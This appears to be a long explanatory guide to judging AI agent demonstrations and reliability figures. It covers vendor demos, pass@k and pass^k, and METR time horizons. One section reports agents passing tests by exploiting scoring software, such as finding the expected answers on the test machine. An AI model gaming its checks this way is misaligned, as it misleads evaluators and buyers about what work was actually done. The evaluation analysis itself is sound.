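*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, announces criminal charges over the same conduct. Prosecutors allege that Nate used hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre and that Saniger restricted access to the internal display of automation rates. They also allege that he raised more than $40 million, partly because of his claims about AI. Nate later automated some orders with simpler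 programs of a kind that Saniger had told investors it didn't use. No court has tested these allegations at trial. Saniger pleaded not guilty, and as of June 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel, the next status conference in the criminal case was due on 5 November.

If the allegations are true, the investor's test purchase showed that Nate could get an order placed, but not that software could place it. Repeating the test from an account that Nate didn't recognise might not have helped, since contractors would have completed that order too. An investor might have learned more by placing a few dozen orders from unfamiliar accounts in the middle of the night and timing them. The SEC says that Saniger told another investor that an order took ten seconds on average, while manual processing took much longer.

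Accusations of hidden human labour need checking too. Many people repeated the claim that Builder.ai, which built software for clients, had faked its AI with 700 engineers. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”* disputes this and describes the company's real AI products, including a chatbot that could be told to add features to a client's software and models that estimated how long a feature would take to build. A company can have both many employees and working AI, so buyers need to know which did the work they saw.

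### What a demonstration can fairly show

Companies can reasonably defend publishing selected demonstrations, since one genuine success is enough to show a capability, however many failures came first. In 2023, a researcher wondering whether any model could work out a cup trick from pictures could learn something from Chen's post, even though the demonstration included hints.

Some demonstrations include the mistakes. At a 2024 conference, Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, showed how he had asked Devin to build a game in which players match speakers' names to their faces. According to AI Engineer, which ran the conference, the photographs in Devin's first version still had the names on them, which gave away the answers. Wu acknowledged that his instructions might not have been precise enough. A buyer can learn more from this demonstration than from a flawless one, because it shows that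 someone still had to try the game and notice the fault.

Early systems also improve, partly because their makers can replace the model inside them. Cognition's *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* reports that Devin was more likely to find the underlying cause of an error with o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, than with the older GPT-4o. In Answer.AI's trial, Devin failed to find such a cause when it kept examining a setup script although the fault was elsewhere. Cognition was testing its own product, but a better model would plausibly help with such failures.

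Users also get better at working with an agent. Liquid AI kept its Devin subscription after the disappointing trial, and *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), by the same engineer, explains why. He had learned to break large pieces of code into smaller ones that could be tested separately, and to expect Devin to do 30% to 50% of the work. Devin was useful, but very different from the autonomous engineer that Cognition had advertised a year earlier.

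Cognition's *Devin annual performance review 2025* (2025) describes how Devin went in 18 months from small projects to use by engineering teams at thousands of companies. Anthropic, which supplies models to Cognition, names Goldman Sachs, Mercedes-Benz and the US Army among the organisations using it. Both companies have an interest in making Devin look successful, and a list of customers doesn't show how often it finishes a job without help. But large organisations would have little reason to keep paying for an agent that failed at 70% of what they asked, as Devin did at Answer.AI. Either Devin has become much more reliable or its customers have learned which tasks to give it, and probably both. An office that rejected Devin today because of those early trials would be relying on evidence almost as outdated as the launch video.

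Other agents do well because their makers give them a narrow job. TechTarget's *AI demos are not enterprise deployment plans* describes one at Aeropuertos Argentina, which manages 35 airports. The agent combines weather forecasts with readings from runway sensors, drafts work orders for clearing snow and checks whether the equipment is available. The company says this cut administrative time by 90%. People still make the final decision, so the result is evidence about an agent working with staff. A demonstration that left the staff out would misrepresent the system, even though the system works.

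### Questions to put to any demonstration

A vendor with a good agent should be able to answer these questions without much trouble.

- **How many attempts did it take?** The vendor should give the number of successes out of all attempts, including any that it stopped early. Chen writes of one puzzle, "We have gotten Gemini to solve it", which leaves open whether that took one attempt or thirty.

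- **Who chose the task?** If the vendor did, the office can ask to see the agent do one that the vendor hasn't prepared for, such as a trip where the obvious hotel is full. It should also compare the original request with what the agent delivered, since Devin's freelance client had asked for something else.

- **What did the editor cut?** An uncut recording with a visible clock would settle how long the run took. The office also needs the full text of the instructions, including anything typed before the recording began, and should ask whether the vendor cleaned up the data beforehand.

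- **Who intervened?** The answer should cover hints, corrections, restarts and approvals, as well as anyone working behind the scenes. Human approval is often sensible, but the office needs to count the time it takes.

- **Who checked the result, and how?** For a booking, someone should look up the reservation with the airline and the hotel. For software, someone should use it and try to change it, which is how Answer.AI discovered that its colour theme did nothing.

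- **Can an outsider repeat it?** The outsider should use an ordinary customer account that the vendor doesn't recognise, give no warning, and run the version that customers can buy. Chen's post included a preview of Gemini answering with pictures and text together, a feature that Google didn't expect to have ready for the first public version.

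## Reading a success rate: one try, any try, every try

A vendor who answers the first of those questions honestly might say its agent books trips correctly 60% of the time. That figure is more useful than a video, but the office still can't tell whether the agent fails on the same trips every time or on different ones.

Researchers use three measures with confusingly similar names. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which a vendor exploits by filming ten attempts and showing only a successful one. Pass^k is the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed.

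Rabanser and colleagues contrast two agents that are both 60% accurate. One always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest. The other has a 60% chance on every task. If each agent tries every task eight times, the results are very different:

| | Same 60% of tasks every time | 60% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass@8 | 60% | 99.9% |
| pass^8 | 60% | 1.7% |

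The second agent has a 0.07% chance (0.4⁸) of failing a task eight times in a row and a 1.7% chance (0.6⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. The consistency score described earlier is 1 for the first agent and 0.04 for the second.

If the company's forty trips are typical of the test, either agent will get about 16 of them wrong. With the first agent, the office could run each kind of trip once, see which 24 work, and give it only those from then on. With the second, succeeding on a trip once doesn't make the agent more likely to succeed on it again, so if the office kept the 24 trips that had worked, the agent would get only about 14 of them right the next time.

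### Estimating from a handful of runs

Suppose a tester runs a task *n* times and the agent succeeds *c* times. The standard estimates are:

- pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)
- pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, or zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The first formula therefore gives the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain at least one success, and the second gives the share that contain only successes.

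If an agent succeeds in 8 runs out of 10, there are 45 ways to choose eight of the 10 runs, and only one of them leaves out both failures. So the estimate of pass^8, the chance that eight runs all succeed, is 1/45, or 2.2%. Many people would instead raise 80% to the eighth power, which gives 16.8%.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain why the shortcut gives too high an answer on average. It in effect draws eight results from the ten runs and can draw the same success more than once, whereas eight new attempts would each have to succeed separately. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the true pass^8 is 16.8%, but the shortcut would give an average of about 29% over many ten-run trials.

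The 2.2% isn't reliable for this agent either, because ten runs of a single task are too few to show how often an agent would succeed eight times in a row. With ten runs, the estimate of pass^8 is 0% after seven or fewer successes, 2.2% after eight, 20% after nine and 100% after ten. Over many sets of ten runs, these estimates average out to the right answer, but any one of them can be far off.

Averaging over many tasks reduces this error, provided that the tester first computes pass^k for each task. Someone who instead raises the average success rate to the eighth power will get 1.7% for both 60% agents, which is badly wrong for the first. For the same reason, a buyer can't work out pass^k from a published pass@1.

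Repeating the same tasks also can't replace testing the agent on more tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent that attempted 20 tasks 20 times each and succeeded in 48% of attempts. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) of 2.5 percentage points. The correct figure was 7.3 points if the 20 tasks were a sample of the work the agent would meet later.

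### What repeated runs have found

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, the customer-service test from which Rabanser and colleagues took their airline cases. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) cite an early τ-bench result in which GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, succeeded in 61% of single attempts at retail tasks but had only a 25% chance of succeeding eight times out of eight. They label the 25% figure "pass@8", which can't be right, because an agent can't be less likely to succeed at least once in eight attempts than in one. Readers can catch such errors by remembering that pass^k is never higher than pass@1, which is never higher than pass@k.

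Agents newer than GPT-4o still show a gap. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking, processing a refund or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. A language model played the customer or employee and revealed some facts only if the agent asked. Software then checked the company's records and failed the attempt if any change was wrong, missing or extra.

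Claude Opus 5, a strong Anthropic model from July 2026, succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have completed only about one task in 3,500 all 20 times. Its results are therefore much closer to those of the first 60% agent than the second, and an office could learn a lot from seeing which tasks it completes. Kimi-K3, an open model, had a success rate only nine percentage points lower but completed 17.6% of the tasks every time.

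Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, was less predictable still. Its pass@1 was 52%. It succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks and every time on about 11%, so its results were mixed on more than three-quarters of them. A seller could truthfully say that this model "can do" nearly nine tasks in ten, but it would often fail for a customer who needed the same job done properly every week.

Some of the variation may come from the simulated customers, which could also respond differently from one run to the next. Real customers vary too, so this doesn't make the test unrealistic, but the agent may not have caused every change in outcome.

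Models with similar overall scores can also differ on particular kinds of work. Claude Opus 5 scored 66.5% overall and GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, scored 65.4%, too close to separate them. On travel and hospitality bookings, however, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 68% of attempts and Claude Opus 5 in only 50%. The office would do better to ask for the booking score than the average.

### Why the same agent gets different results

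Chance is the obvious explanation for these mixed results, since a language model usually picks each word partly at random. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, using OSWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent operates an ordinary computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. One strong agent, which used GPT-5, succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks and succeeded in all ten on about 36%.

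Removing the randomness in word choice had mixed effects on three smaller models. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. Making each agent follow the same written plan on every run didn't solve the problem either. Small differences on the screen can still send an agent down a different path.

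Clearer instructions helped more consistently. When the researchers rewrote the requests to spell out what counted as success, the share of tasks completed in all three tries rose from 45% to 58% for GPT-5, from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 36% to 38% for Kimi 2.5. The researchers took the missing details from the code that scored the test, so some of the attempts originally counted as failures were probably reasonable readings of a vague request. An employee who asks an agent for a hotel "near the client" may likewise get a different one each time, and can fix that by giving a maximum walking time.

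### Reliability beyond repeated success

Even pass^k doesn't measure some things the travel office would want to know, such as whether the agent can tell when it has made a mistake. Rabanser and colleagues divided their four parts of reliability into twelve measures, and newer models improved much more on some measures than on others.

After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Calibration, the match between this stated confidence and the agent's success rate, had improved noticeably. Claude models were the best calibrated, but every agent was overconfident on the customer-service cases.

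The office couldn't tell which itineraries to check from good calibration alone. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every booking and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for good bookings and bad ones. The researchers also measured discrimination, which is how often an agent reports higher confidence in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure. On the general-assistant problems, discrimination hadn't improved noticeably and had worsened in some of the newest models. It had generally improved on the customer-service cases, but even there, for most models, keeping only the highest-confidence answers worked no better than keeping answers at random.

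Newer models also broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was still the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the violations, and they acknowledge that a language model's judgments may be unreliable.

Consistency improved little. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and the cost of a run varied widely, especially on the general-assistant problems. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This doesn't necessarily mean they performed well, since an agent that always fails also gets a perfect consistency score.

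The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. It leaves out safety because a good average could hide a rare disaster. A third of the consistency score depends on whether the agent takes the same path each time, and another third on whether it uses the same resources. An office that cares only about correct bookings could reasonably ignore the path. The slow rise in overall reliability therefore doesn't directly measure how often a customer would see the result change.

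The published scores for how consistently an agent gets the same result on a task may be too high. With only five runs per task, an agent with a 60% chance of success on every task would score about 0.23 for consistency on average, instead of its true 0.04, because a handful of runs can agree by luck. Rabanser and colleagues give another reason to suspect that they overestimated reliability. They turned off random word choice in models that allowed it, but people who want the highest accuracy may need to leave it on.

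### Success rates on longer tasks

A success rate also depends on how long the tasks are. Khanal and colleagues sorted 396 tasks by how long a person would need for them, and ran ten open models on each task three times. The tasks covered programming, web research and document processing. Despite their paper's title, the main results by length are for pass@1:

| Time a person would need | Average of ten models | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 30B |
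|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 74.7% | 75.8% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 44.4% | 47.5% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 37.4% | 22.2% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 54.5% | 34.3% |

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were almost equal on the shortest tasks and 20 points apart on the longest. A buyer who had compared them only on five-minute jobs would not have seen this gap.

The decline was uneven and depended heavily on the kind of work. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, programming scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing scores barely fell, from 0.74 to 0.71. Some documents that would take a person most of an hour take an agent only four to eight actions to process. The researchers capped the number of actions and the amount of text in each run, which may have cut off some long tasks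 that an agent would otherwise have finished. They didn't test the leading commercial models, which they expect to be more reliable.

Buyers gain little from comparing how much a model's results vary on long and short tasks, because its success rates already contain most of that information. Khanal and colleagues argue that buyers should prefer models whose results vary much more on long tasks, because the strongest models in their study had this pattern. But results vary most when the success rate is near 50%, so a fall from 93% to 83% makes them more varied, while a fall from 18% to 5% makes them less varied.

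### Credit for unfinished work

Testers who give partial credit break a task into parts and add up the credit for the parts the agent completed. In one of Khanal and colleagues' programming tasks, an agent earns 25% for finding the cause of a slow database query, 35% for a fix, 20% for keeping the data intact and 20% for passing the supplied tests. An agent that always did the first three but never passed the tests would score 80% without ever finishing the task.

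In a 19-task pilot for the study, Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, earned an average of 55% in partial credit on the few tasks that would take a person two hours or more, but it completed none of them. Under Li and colleagues' test, which requires every check to pass, it would have scored zero. A buyer who sees 55% for one agent and 50% for another therefore needs to know whether both scores measure the same thing.

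Partial credit is useful when a person will finish the job. An agent that has found the flights and a suitable hotel has saved the employee some work even if it couldn't pay. But an agent that earns 80% of the points may save less than 80% of the work. Khanal and colleagues ordered the parts of each task from easiest to hardest, so the last 20% may take the employee longer than the rest. Somebody also has to find out first which parts the agent got wrong.

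### When one success in several is enough

Extra attempts can raise a score without any change to the model. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let agents retry failed tasks up to five times, either with no explanation of the failure or with feedback from a language model playing the user:

| | One attempt | Retries, no explanation | Retries with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 64.5% | 73.0% |
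| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.2% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 62.3% | 72.7% |

GPT-5 did better than Kimi 2.5 in every column, but someone who compared Kimi's last figure with GPT-5's first would conclude that Kimi was far ahead. The retries also depended on knowing which attempts had failed, and the simulated user could use the test's own scoring to explain why. An employee in the travel office would not have that scoring. With clearer instructions and a single attempt, GPT-5's success rate was 68.1%, higher than with retries but no explanation.

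Pass@k is the right measure when a quick, reliable check can identify a successful attempt. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can ask an agent for ten versions of a function and keep one that passes. If the agent gets each version right 20% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 89%. That is the same chance as for the vendor filming ten takes, but the programmer can use the version that works.

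A weaker check takes away much of that benefit. Suppose the tests accept every correct version but also 10% of the wrong ones, and the programmer keeps the first version that passes. At least one version will pass about 96% of the time, but 29% of the versions kept will be wrong. The programmer ends up with a correct function about 69% of the time and can't tell from the test results which functions are wrong.

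Pass@k can also hide an improvement that users would notice. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B further training on tasks of the same general kind, and its pass@1 rose from 52% to 61%. Milletarì, who also worked on that study, and Kundu found that its pass@20 hardly changed. The training had mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already do sometimes. This improvement matters much more to someone who will run each task once than to someone who can run it 20 times and check every result.

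Failed attempts must also do no lasting damage. Li and colleagues restored the company's records to their starting state before each of the 20 runs, but an airline won't undo an agent's purchase of a non-refundable ticket. The travel office could reasonably have its agent draft five itineraries and let the employee choose one. Once the agent is allowed to pay without asking, the office should use pass@1 to estimate how many bookings will go wrong, and pass^k for any trip that the agent must book correctly every week.

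## Reading a time horizon

Because success rates usually fall as tasks get longer, a vendor might instead tell the office how long a task its agent can handle. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. This measure is METR's time horizon, which METR updated in November 2026. A coordinator spends about twenty hours arranging a month of company travel. The head of the office might conclude that the agent can do the job because it takes a person only half a work week.

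### How METR builds the figure

METR starts with a set of tasks, nearly all in software. The Time Horizon 1.1 set, from January 2026, has 228 tasks. The shortest, such as answering a factual question about a programming language, take a programmer a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a tool for testing share-trading strategies, takes about eight hours. The hardest that Lee describes, a robot-control problem, takes about 30 hours.

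METR pays software engineers to do the tasks and times them, usually collecting about four attempts per task. It keeps only the successful attempts and takes the geometric mean of their times. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's figure instead.

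Each agent then gets the same instructions as the engineers and attempts each task several times, while software marks every run as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success and *t* is the human time. A higher α means a more capable agent, and β measures how much success falls each time the task length doubles. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the length at which log₂(*t*) equals α/β. When *p* is 80%, the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by 1.39/β doublings.

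*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5's first published horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon is about 5.5 times as long as the 80% horizon, or 2.45 doublings, which makes β about 0.56. On a curve with that β, GPT-5 would succeed on about 24% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, and on about 90% of tasks one-sixteenth as long.

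The curve is only a convenient summary. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical puzzles and finds it useful for ranking models, but warns that the curve doesn't explain how the models' reasoning fails on harder problems. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the curve also can't show when in a run an agent is most likely to fail.

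### Four ways to misread it

A horizon of a week doesn't mean that the agent works for a week, since the figure counts human working time.

The curve gives only an average over tasks of each length, so an agent with a one-week time horizon may still fail at some shorter tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's repeated runs, 83% of model-task pairs either succeeded every time or failed every time. If length alone had determined the chance of success, only about 60% would have done so. Most of the uncertainty in a 50% success rate is therefore about which tasks the agent can do.

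The average can also be inaccurate. METR originally estimated a time horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. But shash42 (2025) points out in *How to game the METR plot* that the model succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks between one and two hours long. It failed every task between two and four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

People also read a horizon as the length of task that an agent will do dependably, but raising the bar from 50% success to 80% shortens it a great deal. These are early estimates that METR published for three models:

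| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

METR measured GPT-5 on an older set of tasks, so the rows are not strictly comparable. METR later lowered the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours. METR (2026) explains that correcting a curve-fitting mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less.

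Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was 14 times its 80% horizon, compared with about six times for the other two models, but it may still be as dependable as they are on short tasks. METR (2026) notes that the curve it fits to each model's results has too few adjustable numbers to match the top and bottom separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve flattens, and its 80% horizon can fall even though it does short tasks as well as before. METR's staff describe the 80% figure as something of an afterthought. That figure is still closer to what the travel office needs, but it is measured less reliably than the table suggests.

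Finally, the figure does not cover all jobs. METR's tasks are software tasks, and they are easier to specify than most work. METR rates each task on sixteen kinds of messiness, and the average score is 3.2, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). When METR tried its method on questions about videos, the time a person needed was a poor predictor of whether a model would succeed. Results can be far below the published horizons even at an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

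Even on the generous assumption that company travel behaves like METR's tasks, a horizon twice as long as the job doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish it. Suppose the agent had a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the month's travel took 20 hours. If the month were one connected job, the agent would have roughly a 60% chance of completing it. If it were forty separate half-hour bookings, the agent would get each one right about 97% of the time with a success curve as steep as GPT-5's, or 91% with one as flat as Claude Opus 4.6's, so the office should expect between one and four bad bookings.

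### METR's latest results

To estimate a model's time horizon accurately, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes. By the spring of 2026, METR was running short of tasks that the best models usually failed, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest. METR estimated its horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to eight or 20 hours.

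Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to time. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that paying one programmer to do a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could take a month away from their jobs. METR (2026) acknowledged that only five of the 31 long tasks in the January set had times from human testers.

According to Newsroom America, the 20 November update by Kinniment and colleagues adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old set. Faisal, who takes his figures from The Information, says horizons double about every 3.6 months, slightly faster than the four months usually quoted for the earlier chart. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year.

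"About a work week" is a rounded, second-hand figure. Before relying on it, the office should look up METR's interval and the 80% horizon for the specific model the vendor uses. It should also check how many of the longest tasks people have actually done, because if an expert estimates 80 hours for a task that takes 50, the model is credited with 30 hours too many.

### Counting runs in which the agent cheated

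An agent can sometimes pass a test by exploiting the scoring software instead of doing the work, for example by finding the expected answers on the test machine. Evaluators then have to decide how to count that run. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR reported on in June 2026, the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

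A small example shows why the range can be so wide. Suppose that in ten runs an agent succeeds honestly four times, fails honestly three times and cheats three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. On a curve as flat as Claude Opus 4.6's, tasks the agent completes 40% of the time are about 11 times as long as those it completes 70% of the time. A scoring change that raises success rates by 30 percentage points can therefore multiply the horizon by about ten.

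A company that needs the work done should count cheating as failure, since somebody will have to redo it. Researchers who want to know what a model can do have some reason to discard runs with cheating instead, because a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without it. Counting cheating as success is hard to defend for either purpose, except as an upper limit.

### The tasks and the people who timed them

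In METR's original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin also argues that this should have been the headline. Those models are now well over a year old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones, but he is right that a single time horizon can hide a large difference between a model's performance on tidy and messy work.

Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. Most of the tasks in the original study came from HCAST, a collection built by METR, and about 34% of HCAST's tasks have public solutions. He identified 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in the study. Eleven of those contained tasks with public solutions, and the tasks in another ten were public. A model that had memorised a solution during training would seem more capable than it is, and newer models have had more chances to memorise solutions. Memorisation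 could exaggerate both the individual horizons and the trend, but Witkin doesn't show by how much.

Witkin's strongest criticism concerns the people METR timed. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the original study used 286 successful attempts on 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. Three people can't establish how long a typical programmer would take on a particular task, but errors on single tasks partly cancel out over a whole set. A bias that affects all the times in the same direction would matter more, and Witkin thinks METR created one by paying its testers by the hour, because they earned more if they took longer.

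The testers also received bonuses that rewarded speed. By Witkin's own account, the bonus for completing a task was half the hourly rate multiplied by all testers' average time on it, and the fastest tester earned a further bonus of the full hourly rate multiplied by that average. For a tester on $100 an hour, finishing a task that averages four hours brings a $200 bonus, and finishing fastest brings another $400. Taking an extra hour earns $100 more in pay but could lose the tester the $400 bonus. METR thinks the bonuses push its times towards the lower end of what people need, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. But a tester with no hope of being fastest would still earn more by going slowly, so it isn't obvious whether the bonuses or the hourly pay affected the times more.

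If hourly pay had made every human time 50% too long, every horizon would also be 50% too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. At the November rate of growth, models would reach their published horizons about two months later. The trend would be wrong only if the bias differed between short and long tasks, which is possible because METR has measured so few of the longest ones.

METR has found similar trends in other fields, and its defenders cite them as evidence that the original result is sound. In a comment at Transformer, Witkin replies that many of those studies use guessed completion times, that their tasks are just as unrealistic, and that AI companies train their models to do well on all of them. The studies therefore offer less independent support than one would expect from so many.

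### Whether 50% is the wrong bar

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responds to the excitement in May 2026 over Claude Mythos Preview, whose time horizon was so long that some people said it had broken METR's chart. He points out that this was true only at 50% success. The same tasks would still have been hard enough to measure the model's horizon at 80% or 95%, and METR has no data on the 95% or 99% success that many businesses would want. He thinks a chart based on 50% success gives no information about reliable performance.

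That goes slightly too far, because the curve does link the two. If GPT-5's curve stayed accurate at high success rates, its horizon would be about four minutes at 95% and half a minute at 99%. But those figures are too unreliable to plan around, because they depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, and at such high success rates a few badly written tasks or scoring errors would change them completely. Marcus is right that someone who needs a 99% success rate has to measure it directly.

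Choosing 50% also lets METR estimate the time horizon with fewer tasks than 99% would require, because a model's successes and failures are most evenly mixed around 50%.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* makes the opposite complaint, that any fixed success threshold probably understates how fast AI is catching up with people. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so an agent that completes half of week-long tasks may be closer to human performance than one that completes half of ten-minute tasks. The calculation depends heavily on how often METR's testers failed, and the paper acknowledges that it needs better human data. A result as startling as 444 billion minutes is a good reason not to rely on this version of the metric yet.

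### Human time as a measure of difficulty

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus raised a more basic objection. He praised METR's care in building its tasks but thought the exercise had a flawed premise, since the time a person needs is an odd measure of how hard something is for a machine. For example, one METR task, writing code that matches payments across time zones and currencies, took experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. Much of that could be typing and reading a 3,000-word specification, both of which an AI system does very quickly.

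Nguyen and Fithian tested how well human time measures a task's difficulty. They reanalysed 26 models' results on the 228 tasks and estimated each task's difficulty from which models succeeded at it. METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated from the data how much each doubling adds.

Over the whole range, the time a task takes humans predicted its difficulty well, which answers much of Marcus's objection for METR's software tasks. But difficulty hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

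Their method predicted results on unseen tasks better than the standard method on all twelve measures they tried. The improvement came mostly from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models the two methods nearly agreed, so the flat stretch is no reason to distrust the horizons of current agents.

Nguyen and Fithian caution that task difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond the 30 hours that the January set covered. If it levels off again somewhere between one week and one month, a small improvement in a model could greatly lengthen its time horizon. If it rises more steeply, horizons could stall while models continue to improve.

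### What the figure is good for

The trend is better established than any single horizon. When METR moved to its larger set of tasks in January 2026, its new horizon estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. Nguyen and Fithian changed the shape of the curve but don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* reports that many other curves also give an exponential trend. Another commenter thought there was too little data for reliable conclusions, noting that the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than 20.

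The speed of the trend is less certain because it depends on the starting date. On METR's January figures, horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 but about every 89 days since 2024. Forecasts are even less certain. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth patterns to METR's data. All four matched the past about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

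The metric's main strength is that it puts very different models on one scale that people can understand. Most AI tests are useful for only a few years before the best models get nearly everything right. On MMLU, a well-known test of academic knowledge, GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, and errors in the questions make it almost impossible to score above about 93%. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR avoided this problem by combining tests of very different difficulty and using the time humans need for each task as a common scale. Its chart can compare GPT-2, which in 2019 could do tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, with GPT-5, which could do tasks that take about three hours.

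The travel office can use horizons to compare models if the gap is large. A model with a 12-hour horizon is almost certainly better at software than one with a ten-minute horizon, and probably better at other computer work, but a difference between 12 hours and 16 could easily be noise. The doubling time can also help the office decide when to test again. If horizons grow tenfold in a year, a trial from last autumn tested a much weaker agent than the one on sale now, and it would be worth repeating the trial before rejecting the new one.

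## Estimating a long task from its steps

The travel office can roughly estimate the agent's chance of completing a job by breaking the job into steps and asking how often the agent gets each one right. This bases the estimate on the office's own work instead of METR's software tasks. The arithmetic is easy, but people who guess instead of doing it tend to overestimate.

### From one step to many

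Suppose a job has 20 steps that must all go right, and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. Each step fails in 5% of the runs that reach it, so out of 1,000 runs, about 950 get past the first step, 902 past the second, and 857 past the third. Only about 358 get past all 20, so the agent completes the job about 36% of the time. In general, if *n* steps must all go right and each does so with probability *p*, the chance of success is *p*^*n*.

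| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 97% | 90% |

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that one step's result doesn't affect another's, and that nothing repairs a failed step later. Real tasks often break these assumptions, so the formula gives only a first estimate.

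If the Lisbon booking takes about thirty steps, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would book only about one in five such trips correctly. Yet someone watching it would see 19 good steps for every bad one, so the agent would look competent nearly all the time.

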